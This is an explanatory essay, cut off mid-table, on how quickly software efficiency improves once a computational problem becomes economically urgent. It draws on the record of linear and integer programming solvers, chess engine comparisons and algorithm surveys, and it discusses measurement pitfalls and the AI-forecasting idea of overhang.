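# How quickly software efficiency gains arrive once a computational problem becomes economically urgent

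## The question and the terms it needs

A program can become faster because computers improve or because people find a way to do the same job with less computation. The second kind of progress gets less attention, but in some fields it has been larger. People who work on mathematical optimization, which computes the best plan under stated limits, have kept unusually good records of it.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a test on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The model is a linear program, a problem of finding the lowest-cost set of quantities when the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. In November 2002, Bixby ran the first version of CPLEX, a commercial program for such problems released in 1988, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 computer, and it took 29.8 days to finish.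 On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speed-up of about 43,500 times from software alone. Over the same fifteen years, computers became roughly 1,000 times faster, according to 2010 figures from a council that advises the US president, cited by contributors to the online forum LessWrong.

This example is unusually favorable, and Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, had an incentive to choose it. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives a more typical figure. Averaged over a set of test models, linear programming software became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. Software still improved more than hardware, but by a factor of two rather than the factor of forty in the first example.

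Somebody could in principle have written the 2003 program in 1988, but nobody did, partly because nobody knew how and partly because few people were trying. The general question is how large a gain people get from possible speed-ups like this one, and how soon, once a problem becomes valuable and attracts money and talent. A thousandfold gain has very different consequences for planning if it takes two years rather than thirty.

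### Efficiency, slack and urgency

Software efficiency is how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed result on fixed hardware. If C(t) is the computation that the best program of year t needs, the gain between 1988 and 2003 is C(1988) divided by C(2003). The result has to stay the same throughout, for example a proven optimum for the planning model or a set level of play for a chess engine. Gains over different periods can be compared by their doubling time, the time in which efficiency doubles. A 43,500-fold gain over fifteen years is about 15.4 doublings, or roughly one a year.

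Algorithmic slack at a given date is the factor by which better software could still speed up the solution of a problem on existing hardware. If C* is the least computation with which any program could solve the problem, the slack in year t is C(t)/C*. Nobody knows C* for any problem of practical interest, so we can only find a lower bound on slack, and only after better software appears. The planning model had a slack of at least 43,500 when the 1988 program was the best available. (This figure is for a 2002 computer. A 1988 computer might not have had enough memory to hold the model.) The test cannot show how much slack remained in 2003.

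Experts at the time are a poor guide to how much improvement remains. Bixby recounts a general feeling in the mid-1980s that linear programming codes had reached their final maturity after nearly forty years of work, a belief that later proved "totally wrong". Someone who had watched the 1990s could have made the opposite mistake and expected another factor of 3,300 by 2020. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) find a gain of only about a factor of nine for linear programs over those two decades.

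A computational problem is economically urgent when solving it faster is worth enough money to draw a large increase in research and engineering effort. Interest alone does not make a problem urgent in this sense. Oil companies were paying for linear programming by 1960. During the 1970s firms found many new uses for optimization, but most gave up because an application took three or four years to build and the software was too weak. The basic algorithms in the commercial codes hardly changed from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. Then new theory, cheap computers and company databases full of usable data arrived within about ten years, and airlines and supply-chain planners became serious customers. The date chosen for the start of urgency can therefore matter more than any of the speed measurements. Software took thirty years to respond if the urgency began in 1960, but responded almost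 at once if it began in the late 1980s.

### Where the gain comes from

Some of the gain comes from new ideas. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a way of solving linear programs that was fast in theory and usable in practice, and programs based on it were generally available by about 1991. New ideas are probably the hardest part of the gain to speed up by spending more money. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that 10,000 people working for one year would likely not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because the necessary insights are rare and an experiment has to finish before the next step can start. This is an argument about AI research, not a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to any field waiting for a discovery.

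Other gains come from the theoretical backlog, the stock of published ideas that would speed up a program but that nobody has yet built into it. A famous example comes from integer programming, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Ralph Gomory published cutting planes, extra constraints that trim away fractional answers, in 1957, and a string of papers extended the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. But commercial codes relied on a plain tree search from 1975 until 1998, when a new generation of programs added many kinds of cutting planes. On a chart of successive CPLEX versions, Bixby labels that year "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Clearing a backlog takes programming more than discovery, so a surge of money ought to speed it up. This can happen only once, after which further gains depend on new ideas.

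The rest is engineering, which includes better use of memory, faster arithmetic on matrices that consist mostly of zeros, and spreading the work over several processor cores. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in linear programming since 2001 as "quite limited", so engineering and a wider choice of algorithms for any given problem must account for much of the ninefold gain they measured. New hardware can also create new engineering slack, because a program written for one core gets almost no benefit from an eight-core processor until somebody redesigns it.

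Splitting a measured gain between these sources is mostly guesswork. Koch and colleagues decline to do it for commercial solvers, for reasons that apply widely. Vendors do not publish everything they add. One feature can make another more effective, as when one simplification of a problem makes the next one possible. And when a tester switches one feature off, the others often make up part of the loss, so the effects of single features do not add up to the total.

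### Discovery, implementation and adoption

"How soon" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to when someone discovers an idea, when someone builds it into a working program, or when ordinary users start to run that program. The first two can be decades apart. Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex method, now one of the main ways of solving linear programs, in 1954. By the 1970s most codes contained it, but only for use inside the tree search for integer problems. It emerged as a general-purpose solver around 1990, and Bixby dates the mature version in CPLEX to 1994, some forty years after Lemke proposed the method. Most of the improvement came near the end of that period.

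Adoption adds further delay. Koch and colleagues note that a new computer architecture takes several years to come into common use among developers and companies. With AI tools, the lag appears in how deeply paying subscribers use the product. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on the same ChatGPT plan and finds that those at the 95th percentile use seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median subscriber.

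Nearly all the historical data on solvers and chess engines come from tests comparing one release with another, so they date a gain to when it was implemented. They leave out the years an idea went unused after publication and the years customers kept using an old version. A short delay in these data could therefore accompany a long wait before implementation, after it, or both.

### Overhang and discontinuity

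Writers on AI use "overhang" for a surplus waiting to be used, but they do not agree on what is in surplus. Sandberg, reporting a talk he gave with the researcher Carl Shulman, used "hardware overhang" for a world in which computers have kept improving while the software for human-level AI was missing. Once someone writes that software, there is enough hardware to run many copies of it immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in nearly the same way. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) applies it to any situation with enough computing power and suboptimal algorithms, but later calls the same gap a "software overhang". *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses a third name for that situation, and its author acknowledged to a commenter that other people call it a hardware overhang.

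"Overhang" has other senses. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), the surplus builds up during a legal pause on AI development, while chips keep improving. OpenAI's "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author's friends gave several different meanings for that term, and recommends that people either define it or avoid it.

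From here on, a software overhang is a large stock of algorithmic slack that developers could use up quickly. A hardware overhang is existing hardware that would suddenly become far more useful with better software. The two often occur together, since using up a software overhang makes every existing machine more valuable. Both depend on speed as well as size, so a field that would take thirty years to use up a thousandfold slack does not have an overhang.

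A discontinuity is a jump in performance well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls jumps of more than ten years substantial and jumps of more than a hundred years large.

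In the same calculation for the planning model, the software gained a factor of 480 from 1988 to 1997, or 8.9 doublings in nine years. From 1997 to 2003 it gained another factor of about 91, or 6.5 doublings, which took six years instead of the 6.6 expected at the earlier pace. The discontinuity is therefore a little over half a year. With only three data points, a sudden jump could have occurred within either interval, but on this evidence the total gain of 43,500 stayed close to trend. Software can have a great deal of slack and still improve smoothly, so slack alone doesn't prove that a jump is coming.

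### Why forecasters ask, and how to make the estimate

Interest in old solvers and chess programs comes largely from people trying to forecast AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the concern that even if chips cannot improve quickly, AI systems might become dramatically more capable through better software on existing chips. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing how much computation old and new chess engines need to play at the same level. He wanted to know how much future AI would improve if research investment rose massively, especially once AI systems do the research. If a few different fields followed the rule that "doubling R&D doubles performance", he would expect something similar of neural networks. If such returns were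 very rare, he would trust that extrapolation less. He also offered smaller prizes for estimates of how much had ever been spent on chess engines, since it is hard to infer returns from the speed measurements without that number.

One commenter objected that chess is a selected case. A field can have a long and steady record of gains only if no single breakthrough achieved most of them at once. For other problems, one paper cuts the computation by many orders of magnitude, or nearly all the progress has come from hardware. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to optimization solvers too. It is a reason not to rely on any one field, and even agreement among several well-documented fields would be weaker evidence than it looks.

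The first step in the estimate is to measure the gain in software efficiency on a fixed result, excluding the contribution of hardware. The second is to date when the problem became economically urgent, using several candidate dates if the history is as unclear as linear programming's. The third is to measure the effort, in people or money, since a thousandfold gain from twenty programmers and one from twenty thousand imply very different returns. The fourth is to infer from these figures how much room for improvement existed when the effort rose, or at least a lower bound, and how fast developers used it up. The last and least secure step is to apply the result to AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress in a closely related way, as a fall in the training computation needed for a given capability, but it counts better training data as software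 along with better algorithms, and linear programming has no counterpart to training data.

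## Separate software gains from hardware gains

Comparing a new program on a new computer with an old program on an old computer does not show how much of the gain came from software. To separate the two effects, we can run both programs on both computers, which gives four measurements instead of two. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed this design for chess, using a PC and engine from 1997 and a PC and engine from 2021.

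### An example with four cells

Suppose a tester times the 1995 and 2015 releases of a scheduling program, each on a 1995 machine and a 2015 machine. The tester uses one easy problem and one hard problem, and accepts only proven optimal solutions. The times below are invented.

| | 1995 machine | 2015 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, 1995 software | 1,000 s | 10 s |
| Easy problem, 2015 software | 200 s | 1 s |
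| **Software gain, easy problem** | **5×** | **10×** |
| Hard problem, 1995 software | 10,000,000 s | 100,000 s |
| Hard problem, 2015 software | 100,000 s | 100 s |
| **Software gain, hard problem** | **100×** | **1,000×** |

The software gain can correctly be measured as 5, 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the machine and the problem. The new program might keep large tables in memory and divide its work among several processor cores, which helps little on a small machine with one core or on a problem that finishes quickly anyway. A gain that is large only when much computation is used is called scale-dependent, and a single number for it is meaningless unless the tester also reports the machine and the problem.

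The hardware gain varies in the same way. On the easy problem, the new machine is 100 times faster with the old software and 200 times faster with the new. The total improvement, from 1,000 seconds to one, is therefore 5 × 200 or 10 × 100, depending on which change we count first. Writing it as 5 × 100 × 2 is more informative. The 5 is the software gain on the old machine, the 100 is the hardware gain with the old software, and the 2 is the extra gain from using the new software and the new machine together. For the hard problem, the same split is 100 × 100 × 10.

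Four runs can take a lot of resources, so people sometimes compare only the new program on the old machine with the old program on the new machine. In slides from 2015, Bixby said that for integer programs, new software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. In the 2017 version, he gave the figure as 300. He probably calculated these figures by dividing the software speedup since 1991, which he put at over 1.1 million times in 2015, by the gain in machine speed.

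Such a division assumes that the software gain is the same on both machines. In the invented example, dividing the 1,000-fold software gain on the new machine by the 100-fold hardware gain gives the new software a tenfold lead on the hard problem, but the table shows a tie at 100,000 seconds. Running the contest is safer, as researchers studying logic solvers did in their "time leap" test.

### Software adapted to bigger computers

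Paul Christiano proposes dividing progress in computer chess into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. These correspond to the 5, the 100 and the 2 in the easy problem above. He thinks public information is enough to separate the first two factors, but not to measure the third. Adaptation matters for predicting the effect of a research surge because part of the recorded gain may have depended on new machines arriving.

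His experiment consists of two matches, each holding the level of play fixed and varying the computation. In the first, the old engine plays on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. If the new engine needs only 1% as much computation as the old engine, the software gain at the old level of play is a factor of 100. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to beat it. Christiano gives 10,000 times as much as an illustrative answer.

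The match at the old level tends to understate the gain from better software, because developers have mostly stopped working on weak play with tiny amounts of computation. The match at the modern level tends to overstate it, because the old engine has to use far more computation than it was designed for and probably wastes much of it. That result therefore includes adaptation to more computation as well as better software. Most published comparisons use a machine and a level of play somewhere in between, so their results fall between the two and depend on the tester's choice of hardware.

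This bracket may not hold, because a modern program may need more memory than the old machine had. It would then lose at the old level for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its ideas. Christiano would therefore let the tester use whichever modern program works best on a very small computer, with memory matched to the old machine. He would also prefer to exclude opening books, endgame tables and other knowledge that developers produced with large computers, if the old developers lacked the computing power to produce it. Otherwise, gains from using better hardware during preparation would be counted as software gains.

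If research surges while chips stay the same, the lower figure is the safer guide. But it could be too low if the machines are recent and programmers are still adapting to them.

### How the measurements go wrong

Even with the right four cells, how a tester averages over many problems can greatly change the result. Suppose the new release solves three problems in 5, 10 and 30 seconds. The old release needs 10 seconds for the first, 1,000 for the second and 3 million (about 35 days) for the third. The true speed-ups are 2, 100 and 100,000, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 270. If the tester stops every run after 30,000 seconds and leaves out the problem the old release failed to solve, the mean falls to 14. If the tester keeps that problem and enters 30,000 seconds as the old time, the mean is 58.

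Both errors can be detected. When a tester drops unsolved problems, the average covers fewer problems than the test set contains. When a time limit caps the speed-up, many of the old software's run times equal the limit, and the measured gain rises if the tester allows longer runs.

In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve releases of CPLEX on 1,892 integer programs with a time limit of 30,000 seconds. If the newest release took 100 seconds to solve a model, comparing it directly with the oldest could not show more than a 300-fold speed-up. Bixby instead compared each release with the next and multiplied the speed-ups, for a total of over 29,000-fold. Each comparison used the models that at least one of the two releases had solved, so the early comparisons used models that software of the early 1990s could handle, and the later ones used a harder collection. This method reduces the effect of the time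 limit, but the total isn't the gain on any fixed set of models, and Bixby calls it "projected".

His average gain of 3,300 for linear programs counts only the fastest of the three algorithms he ran on each model, and he concedes that "one can argue whether this is a legitimate approach". A user who does not know in advance which will be fastest could run all three at once and stop when one finishes. That takes three times the computation, so the method overstates the gain by at most a factor of three, which is small next to 3,300.

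Tuning to the benchmark is harder to detect from a single test. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) raises this concern about a recurring competition among programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The organizers publish their problems and reuse some, so developers can optimize for problems they already know. The organizers also generate new random problems from the same distributions. If programs improve much more on the reused problems than on new ones of the same kind, tuning is the likely reason.

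Another reason for caution is that a measured gain can shrink when the same developers measure it again. Bixby reported in 2012 that Gurobi 5.0 solved integer programs 16.2 times as fast as Gurobi 1.0. His slides put the same speed-up at 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. Developers test each release against the models they have at the time, so the gain may look smaller on models collected later. A different test computer could also have lowered the figure.

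The choice of instance can matter far more than any of this. Slides from ZIB (2009), a research institute in Berlin, describe a meat-processing company that used a linear program with 250,000 constraints to decide how to cut up beef. The 1988 version of CPLEX answered a typical query in 4.4 seconds, and the 2003 version took 0.7 seconds, making it about six times faster. On the production-planning model, the same two versions differed by a factor of 43,500. The beef queries started from an earlier solution and added only a few constraints, so better software had much less work to save.

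The beef company needed an answer within ten seconds. By the slides' estimate, the 1997 software would have taken 24 seconds on a PC of its day. Faster hardware alone would have been enough for this customer, because even the 1988 software met the target on the newer machine.

### Where the 43,000-fold figure came from

The planning model became the source of a claim about algorithms in general. Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher at ZIB, used Bixby's example in a 2009 talk, and the US President's science advisers included it in a 2010 report on information technology. The model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The advisers attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and roughly 43,000 to algorithms. Their report, as quoted on the forum page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware?*, introduces the case as "just one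 example" provided by Grötschel. Grace later judged that the example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

The 82-year figure was almost certainly calculated rather than measured, because it equals Bixby's 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000. Bixby measured the old and new software on a 2002 machine, which fills two of the four cells. Both cells for a 1988 machine are missing. If the 2003 software also ran 1,000 times slower on the older machine, it would have needed about 16 hours there, provided the model fit in memory.

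The word "algorithms" is also misleading. According to Bixby's slides, this test used the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Most of the 43,000-fold gain must therefore have come from better ways of carrying out a method that was over forty years old when CPLEX appeared.

People soon began repeating the claim without its qualification. In March 2011 *The New York Times* ran an article on the report. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, repeats a quotation from Edward Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report. Lazowska said that gains from algorithms made even those of Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, "look trivial". In April 2012 a forum user asked about a version of the claim that omitted production planning. Another user checked the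 report and replied that this version was a paraphrase without enough context.

Grötschel (2013), in *Solving Linear Programs*, a lecture to students in Berlin, credits Bixby's slides and uses the more representative average over many models instead. Even this average can be misreported. A Gurobi company article, *Mathematical Optimization Past, Present, and Future (Part 2)*, states that linear programming algorithms became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004. That figure is the 3,300-fold software gain multiplied by the 1,600-fold hardware gain, so the article attributes both gains to software.

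### What broader samples show

Grace looked at satisfiability, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. In these fields, software gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. Since such gains compound, it is natural to read this comparison in doublings, so that if hardware doubled performance ten times, software doubled it five to ten times. Software's relative contribution was much larger in the planning model, where it accounted for over fifteen doublings and hardware for about ten.

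The estimate is rough because Grace mostly subtracted an approximate hardware contribution from a field's total improvement, which is weaker evidence than running four cells. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time spent on records also rose about ten-thousandfold, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from software. Selection bias is also a problem. Satisfiability programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, and much faster in surveys where the problems were chosen afterwards. Grace recommends giving more weight to tests planned before the results were known. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100 percent range "with low confidence" and notes that nobody had updated the findings since 2013.

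*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) studied 113 families of algorithms, chosen because they were important enough to be covered in a set of 57 textbooks, regardless of whether they were known to have improved. It traced their improvements through more than 1,137 research papers, counting an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the worst-case rate at which the number of steps grows with the problem size, n. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n steps saves a factor of about 100 when n is 1,000, and about 50,000 when n is one million. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on problem size, as it does in the invented example.

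| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Doubling time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

Around half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because a method whose step count grows as a fixed power of n replaced one whose step count grows exponentially. Some of the flat families had no room left for more than constant-factor gains. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a later study by Liu and colleagues, which found that about half of the problems in its dataset already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate. Other families may be flat because few people worked on them, but Sherry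 and Thompson have no data on effort, so they can't identify which ones.

These counts are of theoretical steps, so they can differ from gains in practice. Sherry and Thompson's measure would not count the 43,500-fold gain on the planning model, because the simplex method's worst-case growth rate did not change. It does count some matrix multiplication methods as progress even though, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. Larger hidden constant factors could cancel such theoretical gains, but in the 65 percent of families where Sherry and Thompson could check, these factors had not generally grown.

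The choice of measure probably also explains why Grace found mostly incremental progress on a scale of years, while Sherry and Thompson found large and infrequent jumps. Any improvement in an algorithm's growth rate shows up as a jump. A working program also gains from many small improvements between jumps, which smooth the curve.

Sherry and Thompson count only exact algorithms, so they could have missed larger savings from approximate algorithms, which accept slightly wrong answers. Li and colleagues studied 118 problems and found that only about 20 percent had benefited significantly from approximation. When they converted the gains into yearly rates for particular problem sizes and error tolerances, 85 to 90 percent of problems showed no noticeable speed-up, while most of the rest gained enormously.

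Gains have been large for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes if a route up to 1.5 times the shortest length is acceptable. This difference counts as a gain in software efficiency only if the approximate answer was always good enough, so a tester has to set the acceptable error before comparing programs.

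For a problem with no track record of its own, these surveys suggest a roughly even chance that better algorithms will bring almost no gain, and perhaps a one-in-seven chance that they will bring a transformative one. Engineering gains would be additional. However, the surveys cover decades of mostly ordinary effort and don't measure how progress changes when a problem starts to attract money.

### How to date the start of urgency

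To measure how quickly software gains follow urgency, we need to compare the efficiency record with when the problem became urgent. No single event marks this reliably, but several kinds of evidence help.

One way to date when a problem became urgent is by its first large buyers. The first commercial linear programming code reached the market in 1954, according to Grötschel, and the early users of integer programming in the 1960s included British Petroleum and the UK National Coal Board. But integer programming codes later stagnated for decades, so even buyers this large can be content with the software they have. A first sale is therefore better treated as the earliest date the problem could have become urgent.

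New vendors are stronger evidence, because they have to hire people to write competing programs. Bixby first sold his linear programming code in 1987, to the oil company Amoco, a year before the first release of CPLEX (Gurobi, 2022). At about the same time, IBM released a replacement for its old program, and AT&T tried to sell a system based on Karmarkar's method. Several entrants within a few years suggest that the market had changed. Research funders had not noticed. Bixby had "zero success" in getting grants for work on linear programming computation in 1987 and 1988, so dating urgency by public grants would have placed it too late.

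Vendors may also enter a market because the software has just improved. Karmarkar's paper came before most of these companies acted, so part of the gain prompted the investment. Treating the whole gain as a response to investment would therefore overstate investment's effect.

Prizes and competitions have exact dates, and sponsors usually announce them before the results exist. The RSA factoring challenge ran from 1991 to 2007, and the SAT competition began in 2002. Sponsors of the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000, offered programs larger prizes for beating strong young players with smaller handicaps. Yet most of the Go programs Grace lists, as of 2013, came from individuals, pairs or university groups. A prize shows that a sponsor cared about a problem, but the problem was not urgent in the sense used here unless effort also rose by a large amount. A new competition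 can also make progress appear to start later than it did, because good measurements often begin with the competition and earlier progress goes unrecorded.

The most direct evidence that a problem has become urgent is growth in the number of people working on it or in spending on it, but this is also the hardest evidence to collect. Grace notes that even when a chess program has a single author, we don't know how many hours that person spent or how many ideas came from the wider community. Counts of authors at a field's main conferences and of developers at its vendors are imperfect substitutes. They should be compared with growth in computer science as a whole, because publications have risen in almost every field. To date the urgency, we only need to find the year when growth clearly sped up, whereas fitting a model of returns requires figures for every year.

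## Read the record of linear and integer programming

Suppose a garage is planning one day of repairs. An overhaul earns $300 and takes two hours on the lift and one hour of an electrician's time. A rewiring job earns $200 and takes one hour on the lift and three hours of an electrician's time. The lift is free for seven hours, and the electricians can work nine hours between them. If x is the number of overhauls and y the number of rewiring jobs, the garage has to choose x and y, neither below zero, to

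maximize 300x + 200y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 7 and x + 3y ≤ 9.

This is a linear program. On a graph, the plans that satisfy every constraint fill a four-sided area, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better. Here it can start with no jobs, move to 3.5 overhauls worth $1,050, and then to 2.4 overhauls and 2.2 rewiring jobs worth $1,160, where it stops. In a real model with a million constraints, each move requires work on a huge system of equations.

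The dual simplex method starts with a plan that looks too good because it breaks some constraints, and repairs the violations one by one. It is useful when someone adds a constraint to a solved problem, because the old answer is usually a plan of this kind. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the area of allowed plans instead of along its edges. They need few steps, but each step takes a lot of computation.

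The garage can't do 2.4 overhauls. Requiring every quantity to be a whole number turns the problem into an integer program, and requiring it of only some quantities makes a mixed-integer program. Rounding to two jobs of each kind earns $1,000, while three overhauls and one rewiring job earn $1,100. Branch and bound finds the better plan by splitting the problem in two, one with at most two overhauls and one with at least three, and solving each as a linear program. The best plan in the second is three overhauls and one rewiring job, which is in whole numbers. The first can't earn more than $1,067 even with fractions, so the solver discards it. In larger problems the splitting continues and can produce a tree of millions of subproblems.

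A cutting plane can make the split unnecessary. Two-fifths of the lift constraint plus one-fifth of the electricians' constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.6. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can't exceed 4. Adding the constraint x + y ≤ 4 removes the fractional answer but no whole-number plans, and the simplex method then finds the $1,100 plan directly. Good cuts can therefore save much more time than faster arithmetic, because they eliminate subproblems the solver would otherwise have to work through.

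### Oil companies, Karmarkar and the airlines

In 1953, George Dantzig's group at the RAND Corporation took about eight hours to solve a diet-planning problem with 26 constraints, and spent much of that time feeding cards into the machine by hand. According to Bixby, a descendant of their program could handle 1,024 constraints by 1962. Each new program ran on a new computer, so we can't tell how much of this growth came from software.

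Oil companies were the main early customers, and Bixby (2020) describes them as the chief funders of research on linear programming computation in the 1970s. Despite this funding, the basic methods stopped improving after the early 1970s, and developers spent much of their effort tuning the programs in assembly language for particular machines.

Some of the room for faster software was already visible in the 1980s. A 1986 comparison tested LINDO, a solver for the IBM PC, against IBM's mainframe solver MPSX/370 on 16 small linear programs. LINDO solved 14 of them and was on average 166 times slower. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was about 15 times faster than the PC, so software accounts for the remaining factor of about 11. A better solver for the PC could have given users that gain without any new discovery.

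Five years before Karmarkar's 1984 paper, Leonid Khachiyan proved that his ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But the method was too slow in practice, and developers soon gave it up. Karmarkar's method was practical and had a better bound on its running time, but KORBX, AT&T's commercial system based on it, largely failed. Other researchers noticed that Karmarkar's method was closely related to older work by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick, and used the connection to develop the barrier methods in today's solvers. So even this breakthrough owed part of its practical effect to existing theory.

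Competition from the new barrier methods also revived the simplex method. Developers went looking for inefficiencies in the older method only after this rival appeared. They found better rules for choosing the next move and greatly improved the arithmetic for models whose coefficients are mostly zeros. Bixby writes in 2015 slides that simplex algorithms "unexpectedly kept pace" with barrier methods.

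Customers arrived at about the same time. In the mid-1980s, people in the field considered an airline model with 4,420 constraints unsolvable. In the early 1990s, linear programming became popular, especially with airlines. According to Bixby, tests on customers' models drove the early development of the code that became CPLEX.

The average 3,300-fold software gain between 1988 and 2004 amounts to 11.7 doublings, or one every 1.4 years. The rate of improvement probably varied over time and between models. An earlier study of 677 linear programs, which Koch and colleagues summarize, found a mean speedup of only 2.3-fold from 1997 to 2001, or one doubling every 3.3 years. Models with more than 500,000 constraints sped up more than 20-fold over those years.

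Progress in linear programming nearly stopped after 2004, and in 2012 Bixby wrote that there had been "essentially no improvements in the standard LP algorithms" since then. By that time, practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, and only about 2 percent of real integer programs were stuck because their linear programs were too hard. The stall could therefore mean that developers had run out of improvements they knew how to make, or that they had moved to integer programming, where customers still needed more speed.

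### Thirty years of unused ideas

Integer programming had customers in the 1960s, but computers limited what programmers could try. The first commercially used branch-and-bound program ran on an IBM 7094 with only tape storage. It had to follow each branch of the search tree to the bottom before backing up, because jumping between distant subproblems on tape was impractical. Programs for the IBM 360 and its successors could choose more freely which subproblem to examine next. By the mid-1970s these programs were good enough to sell, and their basic methods stayed the same for over twenty years.

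Meanwhile, researchers kept publishing. Manfred Padberg worked on cutting planes for problems with special structure, Egon Balas developed a theory of either-or constraints, and others found ways to simplify a model before the search begins. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Padberg modified IBM's MPSX/370 and solved real problems that had seemed intractable with plain branch and bound. In 1987 Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did much the same with SCICONIC, another commercial program. Vendors thus had working demonstrations on their own software 11 to 15 years before CPLEX 6.5.

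Bixby attributes the delay partly to the success of the 1970s programs, whose dominance "led to stagnation in the field". These programs made integer programming practical for the first time, but they also led customers to expect too much from technology that was still primitive. When projects failed, customers became disillusioned, and vendors had less reason to invest.

The programs were also difficult to build on. Most were closed systems, and a researcher who wanted to add cuts during a run had trouble calling the linear programming part separately. Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland had this problem with MPSX/370 when they worked on the traveling salesman problem. They remarked that better methods for finding cuts might have been worth programming if the package had been better suited to adding constraints. CPLEX later offered its linear programming code as a library that other programs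 could call, and nearly all its successors copied the design.

Cutting planes probably also needed a better linear programming solver. Each cut adds a constraint to a problem the solver has just solved, which suits the dual simplex method. That method matured in CPLEX in 1994, and that release solved integer programs nearly 5.5 times as fast as the previous one. If a vendor had built in all the cuts in 1985, the gain might have been much smaller than in 1998.

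In 1998 Edward Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who had recently joined the company, led the effort to put as many of the old ideas as possible into CPLEX 6.5. It ran more than ten times as fast as version 6.0, the largest gain of any release. Bixby also credits the two with many new ideas and unusual skill in software engineering, so the old ideas don't account for the whole speedup. He has a stake in the story, but other evidence supports his emphasis on old theory. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that switched off one type of cut at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cut, the oldest of them, dating from 1960, hurt performance most.

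On one supply-chain model in Bixby's slides, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 subproblems before it proved that it had the best plan. The 2007 version added 215 cuts and needed only 12 subproblems.

Even so, most of the recorded progress came from other releases. Bixby's projected 29,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2007 is 14.8 doublings. The tenfold gain of 1998 accounts for 3.3 of these, or a little over a fifth, and the mature dual simplex method for another 2.5. A user who upgraded in 1998 would have seen a sudden jump, which was clearly the largest in a series of sizable improvements over the whole period.

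### The slowdown after 2002

Several later studies compared an old and a new version of CPLEX directly on the same models. Koch and colleagues collect the results, and the table below adds the implied doubling times. The last row covers Gurobi, whose first version was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, and comes from the vendor's own slides.

| Versions compared | Integer programs tested | Mean speedup | Doubling time |
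|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9× | 2.6 years |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | 12× | 1.4 years |
| CPLEX 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.7× | 4.5 years |
| Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to 6.5 (2015) | not given | 38.6× | 1.1 years |

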